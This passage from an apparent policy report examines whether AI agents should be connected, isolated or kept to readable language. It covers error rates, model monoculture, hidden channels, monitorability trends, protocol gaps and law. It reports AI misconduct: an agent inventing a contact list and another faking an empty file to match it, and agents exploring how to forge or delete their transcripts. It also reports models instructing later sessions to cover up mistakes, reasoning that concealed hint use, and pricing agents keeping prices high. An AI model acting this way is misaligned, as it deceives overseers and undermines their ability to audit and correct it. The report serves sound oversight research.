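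A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps explain why a coordinator can still be useful. Suppose each of *n* agents independently gets its part of a job wrong with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The group then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With four agents and a *p* of 5%, this is 18.5%, or 3.7 times the failure rate of one agent doing one part. If a coordinator sees all the work and fixes three mistakes in four, the group's failure rate falls to 4.9%. In this model, the group's failure rate is at most *n* times that of one agent. The main experiments used at most four agents, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something other than failed results.

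The centralised groups also differed from the independent groups in two ways, because their agents had both a way to communicate and a checker. Kim and colleagues deliberately prevented the final step in independent groups from comparing the agents' answers. A program that flagged disagreements might have caught many mistakes without letting the agents communicate. The results are therefore better evidence for checking agents' work than for letting agents talk to each other.

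The best arrangement also depended on the task. In financial analysis, centralised groups completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. Agents could research a company's filings, news and operations separately, and the coordinator could combine what they found. Even the independent groups did much better than single agents on these tasks.

In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, single agents completed 56.8% of tasks, centralised groups 28.2% and independent groups 17.0%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised group, one agent handled the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third was left with the only necessary work. On command-line tasks, independent groups did better than centralised ones (35.0% against 27.8%), though each model attempted only 20 tasks in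 each arrangement.

### Agents that match without talking

Isolation doesn't make agents' decisions independent if the agents are copies of one model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some could give any valid answer, while others had to match or differ from another player's answer without communicating.

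| Task | Two people agreed | Two copies of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Copies of a model are better at matching each other's answers because they have the same habits. If a model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Tokyo" 20% of the time, two copies will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The same habits hurt when the agents should differ. Two agents that each pick at random from 20 cities will agree only 5% of the time, but models are poor at picking at random. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time even when told to differ.

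Using different models made the answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. When the models had no reason to match or differ, pairs agreed 36% of the time on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may give more varied answers.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on similar games and found that they often coordinated as well as people or better. Models from the same family coordinated particularly well. But models often failed when the obvious choice depended on culture, and extra reasoning did not help. One model sometimes reasoned at length and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

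Choosing the same city is much easier than planning a multi-stage attack, which usually requires agents to report what they have found. So isolation prevents much of what present agents might do together. It would prevent less if Yudkowsky is right that far more capable systems could make deals by reasoning about each other's code. Even today, an operator who counts copies of a model as independent safeguards will underestimate the risk. In the pharmacy example, a flaw in the model that all ten agents run on could make the one-in-100-quadrillion event fairly common.

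### Files, prices and web pages

Agents with no messaging system can still influence each other through the things they work on. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. While agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of saying there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

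Reid and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that the shared files spread this belief without any message being sent, because the agents also had a group chat and o3 had asked about the list directly. But the empty file clearly helped keep the mistake alive, and turning off the chat would not have removed it.

Agents that are unaware of each other can still affect each other through prices. Suppose a thousand shops' agents all buy the cheapest bottled water. One supplier cuts its price by a cent, and they all switch to it the same morning. It runs short and raises its price, so they all move to the next supplier, where the same thing happens. Reid and colleagues say this kind of loop could occur in insurance and energy markets. Automated trading by simpler programs already contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which briefly wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The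 pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied also kept prices high, although prices were the only channel between them.

An operator could block these routes by giving each agent its own files and cutting off its access to prices and the web, but complete isolation would make many agents useless. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to see prices to do its job.

### What connection makes possible

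Experiments by Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence that agents can catch each other's mistakes. Groups whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while groups whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more.

However, a checker that runs on a similar model may miss the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. One possible explanation it gives is that better models argue more persuasively, including for wrong answers.

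There is less evidence that agents can usefully warn each other. Agents posted warnings in Microsoft's live network and on OpenAI's unplanned message board, and some of Microsoft's agents later refused attacks that had worked before. But neither case included a similar group without warnings for comparison, and neither shows how well warnings would work against an attacker who posted fake ones.

The case for binding agreements rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest tools such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically when its conditions are met. A shop's agent could then pay in advance and get the money back if the water didn't arrive. But the same tool could strengthen a cartel, for instance by preventing the one-cent undercut in the vending-machine simulation, so providers of such contracts would need to refuse some of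 them.

Connecting agents could also plausibly speed up incident reports, though nobody has measured this benefit here. If one company finds that a certain message makes its agents leak data, others could block that message before it reaches theirs. Reid and colleagues want shared agreements to require such reports, since companies otherwise have to discover each fault for themselves. Agents could send alerts within seconds, but staff could also share reports while the companies kept their agents apart.

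Common standards might also make it easier for users to leave a supplier with unsafe agents. Reid and colleagues warn that incompatible systems for proving an agent's identity could lock customers in to one vendor, though this too is an argument rather than a finding. Very easy switching has its own risk. Hammond and colleagues point out that if AI assistants moved many people's savings to a better account at once, they could cause a bank run.

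### Between isolation and an open network

One compromise between no channels between agents and unlimited ones is to send every message through a hub. The hub gives the operator one place to record messages, check work and cut off an agent that misbehaves. But it is a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls it can reach every agent. Hubs also slow the work down. In the scaling study, centralised groups took almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

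Operators can also limit what agents send. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot writes an ordinary message that omits the departure airport, so the booking agent guesses, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent sees that the airport is missing and asks for it. A form with fixed fields also leaves less room for a planted instruction, although it can't ensure that both agents interpret a word such as "deadline" in the same way.

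Other options include letting agents contact only approved partners, having a separate program reword messages to disrupt hidden instructions, and delaying deals so that people have time to cancel them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "multi-agent security tax", meaning that tighter controls like these reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents worse at working together. According to the survey, how to avoid this trade-off in large networks is still an open problem.

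SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact before they meet in real use. Mistakes there would do little harm, and operators could keep the agents apart elsewhere until they knew more. The tests could not cover every combination of agents, but testing even the common pairs might reveal clashes like the one between American and Indian driving rules.

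### Where the evidence points

The table below brings together evidence from this section's experiments and the earlier ones on teamwork, pricing and attacks.

| Condition | What the evidence favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, and agents need each other's information | Connection | Teams in a survival game lost more than half their score on joint tasks without messages |
| Same goal, but each step depends on the last | Neither | A single agent beat every kind of group at Minecraft planning |
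| Conflicting goals, and a deal would hurt outsiders | Separation, weakly | Messages between sellers raised asking prices, but some sellers kept prices high without them |
| Conflicting goals, and a deal would end a fight | Connection, weakly | Rival programming agents often reached truces after leaving notes, but there was no comparison without a channel |
| Same model | Neither | Copies act alike when apart and may miss the same errors when checking each other |
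| Different models | Neither | Their decisions are more varied, but mixed teams often coordinate worse |
| Channel open to strangers | Separation | Harmful messages have passed between agents that serve different people |
| Channel closed to strangers, with a checker | Connection | Checking reduced factual errors |
| Low stakes | Connection, if it improves the work | Mistakes are cheap, and operators can disconnect agents that do badly |
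| High stakes | Neither | The experiments do not compare connected and separate agents where a mistake would be catastrophic |

These conditions can conflict. A hospital's agents may share a goal and need each other's information, which favours connecting them, but they may also read emails from strangers, which favours keeping them apart. The hospital could connect its own agents through a hub and assign outside email to an agent that cannot order medicines. That would keep most of the benefit of connecting the agents and limit what an attacker could do through the connection.

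High stakes can be a reason to separate agents, because a mistake that spreads can't always be undone, but agents that fail to coordinate can also do irreversible harm, for example by blocking an ambulance. SIPRI describes a hypothetical laboratory experiment in which several agents work with dangerous pathogens and a misunderstanding about safety rules could release one. If those agents couldn't communicate, one might open a container without knowing that another had switched off the ventilation. It might be safer to give the whole experiment to one agent, or to connect the agents through a hub and require a person to approve any irreversible step.

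## Can people keep the language between agents readable?

An operator who connects agents through a hub can record everything they send each other, but the record is useful only if somebody can follow it. Several people who worry about agents' communication would therefore let agents talk only in language that people can understand, as a compromise between isolating them and leaving them alone.

### Who wants a rule

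Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema that agents would at some point develop their own language, and wondered whether people should then unplug the computers. Schmidt said of agents that communicate and act in ways humans can't understand, "That's the limit, in my view." Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, raised a similar worry on the One Decision podcast in July 2025. Hinton said it would be no surprise if machines developed their own language for thinking, so that "we have no idea what they're thinking".

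Neither proposed a detailed rule. The same month, Hinton endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. It asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning, and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release models.

Microsoft went further on 14 September 2026, when its AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company wants the 37-page draft to guide its models from 2027 onwards. According to Scribner, the draft prohibits Microsoft's models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes the draft's reason: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

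Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, presented the code mainly as a matter of control. "We don't want to create something that we can't control," he told Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*, and he called on AI companies to disclose their models' abilities to "responsible third parties".

Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not other developers' models that Microsoft hosts. A customer could therefore run another developer's agents on Microsoft's computers without this prohibition.

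Incident investigators have a more practical reason to want readable language. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR read about 1,300 raw transcripts of agents' reasoning. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, told CNN that a future investigator might open such records and find that "it'll all just be numbers everywhere" (Eadicicco, 2026, *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*).

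### Who disagrees

Researchers who build wordless systems mostly defend them as faster than text. Fu and colleagues also consider text ambiguous. If both points are right, a rule requiring agents to use words would slow them down and give them more chances to misunderstand each other.

Other critics think the alarm is premature. Spider's Web headlined its article on Microsoft's warning with the claim that the internet had panicked without evidence. Modern Robotics & A.I. advises readers to treat the warning as a sign of where things are heading, "not proof of secret plotting". These are fair criticisms of the claim that agents already talk this way, but they are weaker arguments against a rule, because a ban on wordless messages would cause the least disruption before companies had built products that depend on such messages.

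A more serious objection is that readable text can still mislead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning disclosed using the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are now old, but the problem is general. A company could forbid neuralese and still read fluent English that leaves out the real reason for a decision.

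Messages between agents are easier to keep readable than private reasoning, because the receiving agent has to act on them. If the shop's agent orders 20 cases of water, its message has to include the order, though it can leave out the reasons. To hide the order from a human reader, the two agents would need a shared code.

The proposal also depends on someone reading the messages. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote in words, but nobody was reading what they wrote, and OpenAI took twelve days to connect the agents with the break-in. Their messages were also clipped and full of local terms, but that was a secondary problem.

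People may also learn to read vectors. Anthropic's interpretability team is building tools that turn a model's internal numbers into words. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the team considers them "not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense". If the tools improve, a ban on vectors will be harder to justify. A rule requiring agents to pass a readability test, whatever they used to communicate, would avoid this problem.

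### What readability would require

Suppose the shop's agent and the supplier's agent make a deal that goes badly wrong. An investigator would need to know what each agent sent and what the messages meant to them. The investigator would also need evidence that this interpretation explains what the agents did.

The record has to include the files and tool results the agents exchanged as well as their messages, and it has to be stored where the agents can't change it. Baronchelli notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident looked into how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. In the policy framework that accompanied Microsoft's December warning, Smith therefore calls for controls outside the model and for records that others can verify independently. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number that software computes from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint.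 If anyone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match.

Operators can't use fingerprints to detect a message that was never recorded. Scribner mentions research in which computers with no internet connection passed information to each other, for instance by manipulating their own hardware. Present agents are more likely to use an unplanned message board, which an operator has to find before recording its messages.

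A record in words has already proved useful. Scribner reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had left instructions telling their own later sessions to cover up mistakes. A reader could recognise these instructions, which would have been much harder if the models had stored them as vectors.

A name on a message doesn't prove who sent it. Agents on OpenAI's unplanned board, for example, could post under any name they liked. A cryptographic signature shows which key signed a message, if someone checks it, but not who is accountable for the agent that holds the key. Smith wants every agent to have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose, and only the permissions it needs for its task.

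### Why plain English may not be enough

Documenting what terms mean is harder. In the simulated town where "clean null" meant that a proper test had found no effect, the phrase became a result code, CLEAN_NULL. What the code meant depended on which tests the grading tool accepted as proper.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of the claims that agents submit are true, and the tool wrongly reports an effect for 5% of the false ones. If the tool accepts small tests that miss 60% of real effects, the chance that a claim marked CLEAN_NULL is true is (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 21%. If it requires larger tests that miss only 10%, the chance is about 4%. An agent that knows which tests the tool accepts might sensibly repeat the test in the first case and drop the claim in the second, but a person who has only the transcript sees the same code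 in both cases.

A glossary could close this gap if each entry gave the rule behind a term, who set it, and when it last changed. Such entries could stay useful for a long time. Baronchelli reports that about half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later. But agents coin many names that never spread, and an entry for each would make the few that matter hard to find. An operator could instead require an entry once a term appears in a tool's output, or once a minimum number of agents use it.

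Agents could also fill in the glossary wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. As a remedy, Baronchelli proposes reading agents' words alongside their actions. For example, the meaning of RESETWATCH, a name from OpenAI's unplanned board, became clear because the system with that name logged when the agents' environment was reset.

### Testing whether an outsider can follow

Reading words alongside actions can be made into a test.

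1. The operator picks exchanges at random from the record and hides what the receiving agent did next.
2. A reader who took no part, either a person or a second model, sees the messages and the glossary and predicts the next action from a list.
3. Another reader makes the same prediction without the messages.
4. A copy of the receiving agent, with its full history, makes the prediction too.

Suppose an outsider predicts correctly 40% of the time without the messages and 70% with them, while the copy, with the messages, is right 90% of the time. The messages improve the outsider's predictions by 30 percentage points and the copy's by up to 50, so the outsider gets 30/50, or 60%, of the available improvement. In the guessing game where agents called featureless objects "red" and "green", an outsider who understood every word but took the colours literally would have got almost none of the improvement.

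This score is rough because the copy can also draw on its memory, which may hold information that no message contained. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation behind GlossoGen, suggests a stricter standard with its idea that a human should be able to take an agent's place. Someone who can predict that the supplier's agent will ship 20 pallets may not know how to write the next message.

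Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If one message in 1,000 misleads the reader, the chance of finding no misleading messages in a random sample of 3,000 is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs to check about 3,000 messages without finding a failure. Even then, the result applies only to messages like those in the sample, and an agent planning something harmful may write differently.

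People can't do much of this reading themselves. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's unplanned board would take one person about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Eadicicco that following the logs of many agents could be like monitoring a thousand people all talking out loud. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical. If the monitor comes from the same model family as the agents, it may understand their local terms better than a person would, and a high score would then overstate how well people can read the messages.

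### Monitoring is getting harder

Britain's AI Security Institute uses a broader idea than readability, called monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. In its pre-release tests of new models, the institute then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on.

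The results appeared on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute still considers monitoring highly useful, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

OpenAI has reported something similar about its model GPT-6 Astra. Eadicicco writes that the company expected its monitors to be less likely to catch misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning than from that of older models. Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI said that if the trend continued, it would lose confidence in its current systems' ability to detect misbehaviour.

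This evidence mostly concerns how single models reason and act, so it doesn't show that messages between agents are becoming less readable. But it does give overseers more reason to value those messages. An agent that doesn't write out its reasoning still has to send requests to other agents, and people can read those requests if they are in words. If agents exchanged vectors instead, people would have to judge the agents mainly by their actions, sometimes after the harm was done.

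### What the protocols leave optional

Lotfi and Karim observe that A2A leaves it to builders to establish identity and trust, and makes its security controls recommended or optional rather than required. The protocol doesn't test whether an agent has the abilities listed on its card. Each conversation has an identification number but no owner, so any agent that has logged in and obtained the number may be able to join, read the history and add to it.

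Passing work between agents also obscures who authorised it, because each agent can identify only its immediate caller. If the shop's agent orders water through a marketplace's agent, the supplier's agent can't check that the shop approved the purchase.

Engineers have already solved much of this problem for other software. Lotfi and Karim list three existing standards:

- **OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange** supports a signed chain of permission, so the supplier could see that the marketplace's agent was acting for the shop.
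- **RFC 8707** lets the shop limit a permission to one recipient, so the supplier couldn't use it to place orders elsewhere.
- **DPoP** ties a permission to the sender's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the permission couldn't use it without the key.

The agent protocols make all of these optional, so the supplier can't assume that the marketplace uses any of them. Agent identifiers and activity logs aren't standard or compulsory either. Lotfi and Karim acknowledge that logs cost money and can compromise privacy, since the shop's messages may include its customers' addresses or its negotiating limits. But they think agents could be easier to audit than the people they replace, because software can keep a structured record of each decision as it happens.

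Two agents could follow the A2A protocol and still exchange neuralese, because A2A lets agents attach files and a file can contain vectors. Better identity checks and logs would not make these messages readable.

### What the law covers

Standards bodies have started by working on how to identify agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how agents should prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. This work could make it easier to trace which agent sent a message, but it doesn't address whether people can understand the message.

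Existing laws also address the question only indirectly. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight, but those duties don't apply yet. The Act also requires AI systems to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but that rule doesn't cover conversations between machines. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Neither law specifies what language agents must use with each other.

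Lotfi and Karim cite MiFID II, the EU's rules for investment firms, as an example of the record-keeping rules that agents will have to satisfy. It requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and keep the records for at least five years. The rules depend on investigators being able to read the messages they obtain, which was a safe assumption as long as people wrote them.

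Microsoft wants Congress to pass a broader law. Its five recommendations, listed in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026), include government evaluations of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. None is explicitly a ban on neuralese. But according to Baronchelli, Microsoft argues in its full report that developers should not be allowed to give advanced agents more autonomy in research and development until they can monitor those agents.

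A legal ban would need to define carefully what it prohibits. Computers constantly exchange data that people can't read directly, such as compressed photographs and encrypted payments, and nobody objects to this because ordinary software can decode it. GibberLink's chirps would be allowed for the same reason. A workable law might cover only messages that affect an agent's decisions and whose meaning no tested method can recover.

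### What readability costs, and who pays

The fourfold speed gain from wordless exchange is an upper estimate of how much readable language slows most jobs, because agents also spend time waiting for websites, programs and people. If agents using readable language spend a share *m* of a job's time generating text, and wordless exchange makes that part four times as fast, they take 1/(1 − 0.75*m*) times as long as wordless agents.

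| Share of time spent generating text | Time a readable group takes, compared with a wordless one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times |

Requiring agents to use words seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In Zou and colleagues' chains, wordless agents scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average than agents that wrote to each other. The wordless agents also reasoned without words, so a rule that covered only messages might reduce accuracy by less than the table shows. Microsoft's draft code covers both messages and reasoning.

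Text takes up much less storage than a model's cache. If the 70,000 items on OpenAI's unplanned board averaged 200 tokens, the text would take up about 56 megabytes. In the cache format of Qwen3-8B, the same tokens would take up about 2 terabytes, or more than 36,000 times as much. A company that had to keep a complete record would therefore lose part of what it saved by having its agents exchange caches instead of text.

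The company that runs the agents pays for readability first, and its customers may later face higher prices or longer waits, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a company would save $30 million a year by letting its agents communicate without words, but this would add one percentage point to the annual chance of a serious incident that costs the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The company's added expected loss is $10 million a year, so it comes out ahead. The added expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $100 million a year, more than three times the saving.

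In a statement that Giella quotes, Suleyman similarly described the aim of regulation as preventing companies from passing AI's risks on to others. A voluntary code does little about this incentive, because a company that follows it has higher costs than competitors that don't, and can drop the code if it falls behind. A law could impose the same cost on every company in a country, though not on rivals abroad.

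A rule that agents must write to each other in words would be easier to accept if it applied only where a hidden message could do serious harm. A hospital might apply it to agents that order medicines, but let agents exchange vectors when sorting old scans for an archive, as long as somebody checked the results.
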